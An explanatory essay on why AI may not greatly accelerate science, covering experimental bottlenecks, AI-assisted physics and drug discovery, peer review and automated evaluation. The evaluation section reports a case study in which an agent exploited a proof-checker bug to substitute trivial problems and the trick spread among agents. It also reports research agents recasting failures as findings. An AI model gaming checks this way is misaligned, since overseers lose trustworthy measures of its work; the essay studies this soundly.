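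Even with a working collider, physicists learn slowly. When they estimate a quantity by counting *N* collisions, the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many collisions and, at a steady collision rate, 100 times as long. A better analyst can learn more from each recorded collision but must still wait for the collider to produce new ones.

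Reasoning can rule out theories that contradict themselves or existing measurements. In fundamental physics, many theories pass both tests, and AI has recently produced another.

### A theory of quantum gravity written with GPT-6 Astra

Physicists have no accepted theory that combines general relativity with quantum mechanics, which describes matter at very small scales. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford University who also works for OpenAI, proposes such a theory for empty space in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026).

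Physicists usually treat gravity as small ripples on a fixed background and calculate in powers of *G*, the constant that sets gravity's strength, but this produces infinities that they cannot remove. Chandrasekaran starts instead from a causal diamond, the region that a signal could pass through on its way from one event to a later one. Its boundary is two cones of light, one spreading out from the earlier event and one closing in on the later. He solves Einstein's constraints on these cones, turns the quantities that remain free into quantum ones, and joins neighbouring regions by summing over every possible state of the boundary they share.

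As a check, he calculates the probability amplitude for a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, to appear and vanish again. He gets a finite answer, although expanding in powers of *G* first gives an infinite one. A much simpler formula shows how this can happen:

∫ dx / (x(1 + gx)) from 1 to ∞ = ln(1 + 1/g)

The right-hand side is finite for every positive *g*. But expanding 1/(1 + *gx*) as 1 − *gx* + … and integrating term by term produces an infinity, because the first term is the integral of 1/*x*.

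Chandrasekaran also derives the Bekenstein–Hawking formula, which makes a black hole's entropy proportional to its area, and a small correction to it that the physicist Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method. The match with Sen matters because Sen found in 2012 that his result seemed to disagree with the one from loop quantum gravity, a rival theory. At low energies, Chandrasekaran recovers Einstein's equations with their first quantum correction. But all these checks compare the new theory with older theory. Nobody has measured a black hole's entropy or Sen's correction to it.

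Physicists give more credit for predicting a result than for explaining one they already know. According to Science 2.0, general relativity accounted for the known drift of Mercury's orbit with nothing adjusted to fit, but physicists still wanted a prediction. In 1919, astronomers tested one during an eclipse by checking whether the Sun bends starlight by twice the Newtonian amount.

Chandrasekaran developed several of the preprint's calculations and proofs in months of exchanges with GPT-6 Astra, which used about 400 million tokens on computing time that OpenAI provided. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that he describes his research as a division of labour in which the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether an answer matters, while AI agents carry out calculations, try alternative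 approaches and review arguments.

Other physicists were mostly unimpressed. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* collects several reactions. Jonathan Oppenheim wrote that the paper comes nowhere near a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. He had also asked Claude to look through it, and Claude listed more than ten faults. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer objected that it contains no testable hypotheses. Nirmalya Kajuri was kinder, calling it an interesting project that took presumably a few months to do what would have taken years before AI.

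Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, dismissed the preprint as worthless in the comments on his blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. He has seen thousands of papers with similar claims about quantum gravity come to nothing. When a commenter replied that the introduction explains its ideas clearly, Woit asked why anyone should spend time on it. The failure of those papers is a good reason not to read this one, but it does not identify a mistake in it.

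*ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) reports a more specific criticism. General relativity gives the same physics whichever coordinates a physicist uses. The critic says the preprint assumes this property as an axiom without proving that any consistent theory has both this property and the others the preprint requires. An appendix argues that gravity in this formulation satisfies a list of axioms, but specialists will have to decide whether that argument supplies the missing proof.

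Checking a theory's reasoning for errors can show only that its conclusions follow from its assumptions. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong at energies around 10^15 times those of the Large Hadron Collider. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the South African physicist Kevin Goldstein expects the world's best theoretical physicists to be machines within five years. But he thinks a unified theory of quantum gravity is highly unlikely soon, mainly because experiments cannot easily reach those energies. Someone, perhaps an AI, may propose an indirect test, but somebody would still have to carry it out.

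### Experiments in sequence

Biologists can usually do the experiment they want, but it often takes too long. More laboratories help if the experiments can run at the same time. Suppose one compound in a million has a useful effect, and a chemist can test many compounds together in one mixture. If she tests half of the remaining candidates each time, she can find the right one in 20 successive tests, because 2^20 is about a million. If each test takes a week, the search takes 20 weeks. With 1,000 robots, she could split the million into 1,000 groups, test every group in the first week, and test each member of the successful group in the second. She would finish in two weeks, but she would need 2,000 tests instead of 20.

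Extra laboratories can test candidates at the same time only if researchers can list those candidates before they start. No biologist in 1980 could have included CRISPR in a list of ways to edit genes, because nobody had yet noticed the DNA sequences it comes from. When the result of one experiment supplies the idea for the next, the two cannot be run at the same time, however many laboratories are available.

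Medical trials have the same limit. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks can finish sooner if it recruits more patients, because twice as many patients have twice as many heart attacks each year. But researchers still have to wait ten years to learn what the drug does to people who take it for that long.

Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tried to measure how much intelligence helps when tests take a fixed time. Luuk, who works for the drug company Pfizer, simulated a researcher testing one hypothesis after another. With probability β the researcher picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of choosing a productive one is

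π = β + (1 − β)r

In a field where one hypothesis in 100 is productive, an ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 chooses a productive one 10.9% of the time, and a superintelligent researcher with β = 0.9 does so 90.1% of the time, which makes the second about eight times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this advantage approaches a limit of 0.9/0.1, or nine times. Even a perfect chooser needed about nine tests to make every available discovery, which took 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit and 902 when each took 100.

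The simulation shows that progress can be slow despite a large advantage in speed. But Luuk fixed the time per test in advance, so the result partly follows from his assumption. A superintelligent biologist might invent a faster test, or an experiment that settles several questions at once, but the simulated researchers can do neither.

### Hebenstreit's estimate for biomedical research

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025), from the Medical University of Vienna, estimates these limits numerically. It divides a research project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication, and treats carrying out the experiment as physical work and the other eight as cognitive. It deliberately leaves out the possibility that simulation will replace experiments.

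They then searched the literature for measured or claimed speed-ups and found 20 in 16 publications. The table gives some of the results they discuss.

| Task | Usual time | With AI or robots | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing measurements of individual cells | 10–20 minutes | 5 minutes | 2–4x |
| Writing a Wikipedia-style science article | 10–40 hours | 8 minutes | 75–300x |
| Comparing gene activity between samples | 10–12 hours | 5 minutes | 120–140x |
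| Making a set of 20 compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7x |
| Running 688 chemistry experiments | Half a day each | 8 days in all | About 40x |

Most of the speed-ups were either below 3x or far higher, above 10x for physical tasks and above 50x for cognitive ones. Hebenstreit and colleagues therefore modelled two levels of AI. At the lower level, which they think current systems can reach as they become more widely used, both kinds of work go twice as fast. At the higher level, AI does expert research with little or no supervision, making physical work 25 times as fast and cognitive work 100 times.

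They call the part of a project that nothing can shorten non-compressible time. Cells have to grow and tumours have to develop, for example. Their formula is

total time = (compressible time / acceleration) + non-compressible time

Their example is a 36-month project, about the length of a doctorate, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work. Three of the physical months are non-compressible. At the higher level of AI the project takes 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months, a tenfold gain, and waiting grows from a twelfth of the project to five-sixths. Even infinitely fast thinking and robots would leave the three months of waiting, so the greatest possible gain is twelvefold.

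Speeding up only the thinking or only the laboratory work saves much less time than speeding up both. If AI does the thinking 100 times as fast but people keep doing the laboratory work at today's pace, the project takes 12.2 months. If the fastest robots do the laboratory work but AI does none of the thinking, it takes 27.4 months.

The three-month wait is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. The next table changes only the wait.

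| Non-compressible months out of 36 | Time with the most advanced AI | Gain | Gain at infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 months | 21x | 36x |
| 3 | 3.6 months | 10x | 12x |
| 6 | 6.5 months | 5.6x | 6x |
| 12 | 12.2 months | 2.9x | 3x |

A study that follows patients for a year would therefore speed up at most threefold, however good the AI. A project that needs only test tubes and computers might speed up far more than tenfold.

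The factors of 25 and 100 are also generous. They come from single tasks under favourable conditions, and some are companies' reports about their own products. Several measure throughput, the amount of work done at once, rather than how soon any one result arrives. The robots in the last row of the first table handled 16 samples in parallel, which is little help to a researcher who needs one result before planning the next experiment. The model also includes ethics approval in the cognitive work that AI can do 100 times as fast, although Hebenstreit and colleagues report that approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. If a single approval still took 50 days, the 3.6 months would lengthen to about 5.2 and the gain would fall from tenfold to sevenfold.

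In another respect the formula may be too pessimistic. It assumes that AI would do the same project faster, but a better scientist might need fewer experiments or choose a faster-growing organism.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers how these factors would apply to projects they had led. The projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the example, with 73% of the time spent on cognitive work. Seven of the eight thought the higher factors overestimated how much AI could speed up forming hypotheses. Seven of eight also thought this about carrying out experiments, as did all seven who answered about designing them. More of them found the higher factors plausible for paperwork, with four of seven accepting the factor for ethics approval, four of eight for writing papers, and three of eight for publication. All eight thought scientists' ability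 to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit.

Eight people are too few to show much about what biomedical researchers in general believe. Even if they were a random sample, seven out of eight would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. They were also judging, in 2025, systems that none of them had used, by imagining their own past projects. The details they gave may be their most useful contribution. One recalled that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another had to measure an effect three months after treatment. Their doubts about hypotheses are opinions about how clever AI can become, and running a laboratory gives them less authority on that question.

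### Amodei's century in a decade

Amodei accepts that experiments on cells and animals take time that AI cannot eliminate, but he still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. His "virtual biologist" would design experiments, direct robots or people to carry them out, and invent new methods of measurement, as well as analyse data.

He argues that a few discoveries drive most of the progress. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as genome sequencing, a better microscope or CRISPR, and that these account for more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, the rate of such discoveries could be ten times higher or more. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made years earlier. They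 often began as cheap side projects, so money was not the main obstacle. Most do not depend on one another, so a million AI biologists could pursue hundreds at once.

Glenn Lockwood, who works on supercomputers, calls the point about repeated success "powerfully compelling". But resources could also explain it, because a scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money, better students and better equipment, which help with the next. The claim that discoveries were possible earlier also needs care, because scientists were doing experiments for much of the wait for CRISPR.

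COVID-19 vaccines are a good test because their dates are public. Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Instant design would have saved less than a week out of eleven months. The rest went on manufacturing and on trials in tens of thousands of people. The design was quick because scientists had spent decades developing the method, and Amodei can fairly say that many more good researchers might have finished that work sooner. Researchers had struggled for years to attract support for messenger RNA vaccines.

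Amodei's forecast also requires major discoveries to come more than ten times as fast as they do now. If they account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues as before, progress runs at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times today's rate. Fifty years of progress would then take about nine years, within his range, but a hundred would take about 18. Amodei argues that the other half mostly follows from the major discoveries. That may be true of a laboratory method, which other biologists can adopt within months, but a new drug still has to go through trials.

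Lockwood quotes Amodei as open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Amodei himself calls the estimate an educated guess. His most persuasive point is that searches for many major tools could run at the same time, but the step from new tools to cures is the weakest part of his argument.

### Getting more out of existing data

Even when new data arrive slowly, a more intelligent system might learn more from existing data. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* makes a strong version of this argument. He imagines a civilisation of very intelligent people who receive pictures from outside their universe, one at a time, with years to think about each. They infer a great deal about the senders' world from very little data. He thinks a superintelligence could do the same with our world, because it would think so much faster than we do.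 He also claims that three video frames of a falling apple could suggest general relativity to it.

Yudkowsky is right that people use evidence wastefully. A yes-or-no observation can at best halve a list of equally likely hypotheses, so 20 well-chosen observations can pick out one hypothesis in a million. A 640-by-480-pixel webcam picture with 8 bits per pixel contains about 2.5 million bits.

However, an observation can help to choose between rival theories only if they predict different results for it. For an apple falling near the Earth, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by a fraction of roughly *GM*/(*Rc*²), or about 7 parts in 10 billion, where *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius and *c* is the speed of light. A webcam might locate the apple to one part in a thousand, so the pictures contain practically nothing that favours Einstein over Newton, even for an ideal reasoner.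 His example supports the view that a superintelligence would be very good at having ideas, which is all he claims here, but the superintelligence would still need a better instrument to test them.

Published papers sometimes contain the pieces of a useful discovery that nobody has put together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Other papers, which did not cite them, reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small controlled trial published in 1989 gave the idea some support. An AI that has read everything could find many such connections, but each would still need its own trial, so faster reading would leave more ideas waiting to be tested.

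### Simulated cells and robotic laboratories

More ambitiously, optimists hope that computers will simulate a living cell well enough for biologists to experiment on the simulation. Niko McCarty shares this hope in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, but argues that biologists must first do a great many real experiments. They cannot yet reliably predict whether a gene from a small plant will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. Although *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, hundreds of its roughly 4,400 genes have unknown functions.

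Cells are hard to simulate partly because related proteins can take over some of a missing protein's work. For example, when scientists deleted the important gene Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns, but the other 60% seemed entirely normal. Most instruments also measure only one kind of molecule at one moment, so researchers learn little from them about how a cell changes. Nobody has yet collected the data a model would need to learn these interactions. This means the data must come first, and how good a simulated cell could be once they exist is still an open question.

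Robots could collect those data. A robotic laboratory can run day and night, with AI choosing each experiment based on the results of the last. One protein-engineering project that Hebenstreit and colleagues describe took six months, compared with the usual six to twelve. The researchers thought better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. The six-month figure, which includes delays in shipping materials, is the one to compare with other laboratories.

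Robots also can't detect faults they have no sensor for. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that failed for six months because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket into the cell cultures. To catch the leak, a robot would have had to detect an oily film in the dish. McCarty was writing in late 2024, and better cameras and models may well solve this, but someone still has to think of looking before a robot can report what its sensors detect.

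Even the "non-compressible" time that cells take to grow can sometimes be shortened. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* every 9.4. Growing a billion cells from one takes 30 divisions, or about ten hours with *E. coli* and under five with *V. natriegens*. McCarty thinks that biologists could also breed faster strains or learn to copy DNA without living cells. None of this would help with experiments on human cells, which divide about once a day, or on diseases such as Alzheimer's, which develop over decades.

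### What AI has found in the laboratory sciences

AlphaFold remains the best example of a computer replacing experiments. Google DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that other scientists had measured over half a century. Those scientists also supplied the question and the blind contest in which AlphaFold 2 proved its accuracy in 2020. The program found the link between sequence and shape, which nobody had managed to work out. Its success supports both McCarty and the optimists, because its predictions did replace measurements, but only after scientists had made a great many of them.

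More recent systems propose hypotheses in words. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating language-model agents. José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain stretches of DNA spread between very different species of bacteria. Within two days, its top-ranked answer was the one his team had reached after years of experiments but had not yet published: the DNA picks up tails from several kinds of virus, and each tail fits different bacteria. But a 2023 paper by his team, which the system could read, had already described how the DNA takes tails from viruses. The AI took the last step in the reasoning after people had asked the question and done all the experiments.

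At Stanford, Gary Peltz asked the same system for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. His team tested three of its suggestions on small lumps of human liver tissue, along with two drugs he had chosen himself. Two of the AI's three worked, and neither of his did. Five drugs are far too few to show whether the AI chooses better than Peltz, and other researchers already knew that drugs of these kinds can reduce scarring.

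Robin, a system from FutureHouse, did more of the cycle. In 2025 it proposed treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It suggested drugs to try, analysed the results and proposed further experiments. These steps led to ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma. People carried out all the laboratory work. The drug worked on cells in a dish, but many drugs that do so later fail in patients.

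Another group of agents, the Virtual Lab at Stanford, designed 92 small antibody-like proteins against the COVID-19 virus by altering four known ones. In laboratory tests, two of the 92 bound better to newer variants. The agents chose the approach and the software, with occasional direction from a human scientist, but nobody could have identified the best two without making and testing the proteins.

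Which AI-designed drug is furthest advanced depends on what counts as AI design. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come last before approval. Chemists at Nimbus Therapeutics had found it with software from Schrödinger that combines physical simulation with machine learning. The chemists already knew which protein to target, and other companies had made drugs against it.

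AI had a larger part in rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine's software picked the target protein and generated the molecule. People made it, tested it in animals and ran the trials. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial could easily produce a different result.

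The company says it went from discovery to a candidate ready for final animal tests in 18 months. Hebenstreit and colleagues say this usually takes at least five to six years. If the later stages still take eight years, cutting the early stage from 5.5 years to 1.5 shortens the whole process from 13.5 years to 9.5. Doing the early work almost four times as fast therefore gets the drug to patients only about 1.4 times as fast. AI could help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail in trials, but a few successes are not enough to show that it does.

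The most prominent claim in materials science came in 2023, when researchers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. People had built the laboratory and selected the targets from computed predictions. Software planned the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a program identified the products from X-ray patterns. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had found no new materials. In many cases the predicted compound had an orderly arrangement of atoms, but the robots had probably made a known compound with the same atoms mixed at random. The robots had worked quickly and well, but the automatic analysis could not distinguish new compounds from known ones.

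A dispute over credit arose in September 2026. Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, but according to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had done much of the experimental work before Claude contributed, and some of what looked like the model's insight may have come from them. Dated records of what the group told Claude and what Claude then proposed could show which ideas were new.

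## Checking, understanding and using what is found

Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866. They were correct, but hardly any biologist used them until 1900, when other botanists reached similar results. Before others can build on a result, somebody has to check it, see that it matters, understand it and find a use for it. People still do most of this work, and they don't get faster at it when machines produce more results.

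### Drafts in hours, checks in weeks

ChatGPT and Claude wrote their joint paper on high-energy physics in hours, but according to Sky News Arabia, people took weeks to check it. If such a draft takes six hours to write and one physicist needs three weeks to check it, the two models could write 1,460 drafts in a year, while ten physicists who did nothing else could check about 170.

Some checks are quicker. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model took 12 hours to prove a formula about gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. The physicists working with it then spent a week checking the calculation by hand and writing the paper. Anthropic researchers had Claude calculate how six particles scatter in a simplified theory, to a precision that a physicist had challenged AI companies to reach. Woit reports in *Some HEP-TH News* that Lance Dixon already had techniques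 for validating the answer.

An expert who checks an AI's work as it goes along can still save a lot of time. In *Vibe physics*, Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes supervising Claude through a calculation and more than 110 drafts, which gave him a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. But the physicist Steve Hsu, who built a published paper around an idea from GPT-5, warns in The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* that non-experts who use AI in frontier research are likely to produce large volumes of subtly incorrect work.

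Experts who check AI answers also make mistakes. The physicists who tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished problems at first marked several of its correct answers as wrong, according to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026). Researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 AI answers that had been marked wrong on six physics tests. Only 12 contained a physics error, as The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports. The rest were marked wrong because of faults such as ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and bad grading. As models improve, faults in the tests and grading will account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong.

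Peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before publication, was unreliable even before AI. In 2014 and 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A developer can exploit this by submitting many weak papers and mentioning only those that are accepted. If each paper has a one in ten chance of acceptance, submitting 20 gives an 88% chance that at least one is accepted.

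### More papers without more progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that AI may increase the number of papers while slowing progress. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox, in which the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 while progress, by any measure they could find, stayed constant or slowed.

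Progress has no agreed unit, so the evidence that it is slowing is indirect. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel Prize-winning discoveries. The scientists rated discoveries from earlier decades about as highly as more recent ones, despite the enormous growth in funding and staff. Park and colleagues found that a shrinking share of papers are "disruptive", meaning that later authors cite them without also citing the earlier work those papers built on. This measure is rough, since it does not count AlphaFold as disruptive.

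Narayanan and Kapoor think the overproduction of papers may be part of the cause. A scientist can read only so many papers a year. When thousands more appear, readers fall back on papers that are already widely cited, and an unfamiliar idea has less chance of reaching enough people to catch on. Universities also reward scientists for the number of papers they publish, so a risky project that might yield one paper after several years is bad for a scientist's career. On this view, using AI to write papers faster would not speed up progress, because the number of papers is not what limits it.

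They also expect more errors. Reviewers rarely examine the code behind a paper, and often can't. Researchers promised to share the data and code behind 1,800 biomedical papers, but for 93% of the papers they did not. Before chatbots made machine learning easier to use, Narayanan and Kapoor had already found that mistakes in using it affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields.

The evidence that progress has slowed relative to effort is stronger than the evidence for why. Researchers in large fields may keep citing the same famous papers because the fields are large, or because the fields are old and their main questions are settled. The argument about attention also assumes that people do the reading. An AI system could read every paper and point out the neglected ones, although Narayanan and Kapoor note that Google Scholar, which also helps people search, seems to have made famous papers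 more famous.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay is about the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders it responds to are predicting something very different. The objection is fair for the part about errors, since a much better system might write sound code and find other people's mistakes. It matters less for the part about attention and careers, because however good the system is, its results would still compete for the same scientists' time as long as people decide what a field accepts.

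Narayanan and Kapoor see AI more broadly as a "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". Genewein and colleagues describe this as the possibility that AGI will matter about as much as the internet or smartphones, and arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. In business, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly because carelessly made products fail publicly and companies that value their reputations become cautious. In science, by contrast, they see researchers adopting AI quickly while the institutions that should catch their mistakes change slowly.

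### What happened when scientists adopted AI

Bisht and colleagues cite the largest study of these effects, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. From titles and abstracts, a language model identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total. Its choices agreed well with those of human experts.

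| Measure | Scientists or papers using AI, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Papers published per scientist each year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations received per scientist each year | 4.84 times as many |
| Time until a junior scientist leads a project | 7.33 years instead of 8.70 |
| Junior scientists per team | 1.99 instead of 2.89 |
| Range of topics | 4.63% narrower |
| How often papers that cite the same work also cite each other | 22% less |

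To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. This distance was shorter for AI papers in all six disciplines, and in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. A single unusual paper can change the maximum distance a lot, but a second measure, which uses the whole distribution, also showed that AI papers are more concentrated.

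Research seems to have narrowed toward topics with plentiful data. AI use was heavier there, while differences in funding and in a topic's earlier popularity explained almost none of the narrowing. The drop in mutual citation suggests that AI papers cluster around a famous result without the dense exchanges that usually mark a new field.

These figures show that AI papers cover less ground than other papers. Science as a whole would have shrunk by 4.63% only if AI papers had replaced the rest. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, such as programs that classify images, and the results for language models are preliminary. When Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, those who used AI still did better, but the researchers concede that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. They also point out that overlapping work can help, because teams working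 on the same question can confirm each other's answers.

Language models may increase the overlap. Two teams used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on the same open problem in quantum cryptography and submitted their solutions three hours apart, according to The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6*. One of the researchers, Prabhanjan Ananth, said that when someone mentions an open problem, the first thing to do now is to see whether GPT solves it. Because both proofs came from the same model, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two groups thinking separately.

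### Agents judged by the people who had done the research

Kirgis and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, tested whether AI agents can judge their own work well enough to do research alone. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the answers. One question was how far engineers can control a language model's personality, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and further computing for experiments. The original researchers then graded the result as they would a conference paper.

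They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. They failed later because of poor judgement. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, presented the negative results as findings, and left more than half of the money for model use unspent.

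The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later identified. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But it listed the fatal faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiment. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

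Two projects are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Nobody gave another human team the same question and six days, and such a team might have scored badly too. Newer models may also do better. The record of how the agents failed is the most informative part, because it can be compared with predictions that twelve of the study's authors made beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on it. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid.

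### The evaluation problem

People judge research slowly, so an AI system that does research by itself needs an automatic measure of quality. This matters most for AI systems that improve other AI systems, because each round of improvement depends on the scores from the last. Genewein and colleagues call the difficulty of providing such a measure the evaluation problem. Fixed tests stop showing improvement once systems reach full marks, people can't grade work that is beyond them, and a system that tries hard enough to raise its score may find a fault in the scoring.

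In a case study by Paglieri and colleagues, a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it.

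Even honest errors in scoring waste much of the benefit of having more ideas. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and a judge's score is the true quality plus a random error that also follows a bell curve. If the best of *n* ideas is on average *m* standard deviations above the mean, and the errors are *r* times as spread out as the true quality, then the idea with the highest score has an expected quality of

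m / √(1 + r²)

About half the variation in NeurIPS review scores was subjective, which corresponds to *r* = 1.

| Number of ideas | Perfect judge | Judge with r = 1 | Judge with r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

A judge with large errors who chooses from a million ideas does no better than a perfect judge who chooses from ten.

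Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems could write new tests for each other, but nobody knows how to make a practical set of such tests that measures general ability. Alternatively, they suggest, engineers could score systems on an open-ended goal such as scientific progress. That is harder to game, but the feedback is rare and slow. For example, Mendel's work on heredity was not widely recognised until 34 years after he published it.

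### Proof checkers, AI reviewers and direct use

Formal proof already does much of the checking in mathematics, and it can do the same for software with a precise specification. But a proof checker can't determine which of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are worth a mathematician's time. Physicists have only begun to write their arguments in a form computers can check. The blogger superposer suspects in *We are in the era of Science Slop* that this is partly why mathematicians have led the way in using AI, and fears that many genuine breakthroughs will go unnoticed among a flood of poor work.

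AI reviewers can work in any field where the mistakes are in the text, the code or the calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, that use AI to look for errors in published papers, and Hsu has a second model check what the first proposes. If each reviewer misses 10% of errors independently, three together miss 0.1%. But if all of them miss the same 5% of errors, perhaps because they learned from the same texts, adding more such reviewers will never catch more than 95%. A reviewer that sees only the paper also can't detect a contaminated sample. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers rejected bad papers, but had no good papers to test the reviewers on, so the reviewers may reject everything.

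Engineers can often skip academic publishing and try the result. A chip designer, for example, can measure whether a new circuit is better. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that improved circuits for production chips, and another that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted repairs. This approach works in software, chip design and much of materials engineering, where trials are cheap and failures show quickly. It works less well in medicine, because regulators require trials before anyone can sell a drug, and it does not help with a theory of the early universe, which has no practical application to try.

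New tools can also take time to bring benefits because people and workplaces have to adapt to them. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman sees a return of the productivity paradox, economists' name for the spread of computers through offices for years without any visible gain in output. Factories had also gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the buildings around them. The eight biomedical researchers consulted by Hebenstreit's team also expected scientists' ability to absorb new tools to limit progress.

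### Results that nobody understands

Logan Wright of Yale, whose team lets Claude control the laser pulses in an experiment on a rubidium atom, expects AI will soon design an experiment that people cannot understand. Physicists would then have to decide whether its result counts as science. In *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?* (2026), the philosopher Alessandra Buccella argues that scientists create knowledge together, through skilled practice, debate and shared standards, so a model's output is not scientific knowledge by itself. She says that even AlphaFold only makes it easier to analyse what people already knew. That seems too strict, because in a blind contest AlphaFold 2 correctly predicted protein structures that its makers had never seen.

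People can also know that something is true without knowing why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they were right to believe that it worked. Similarly, a mathematician who trusts a sound proof checker can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. Such understanding matters more in some fields than in others.

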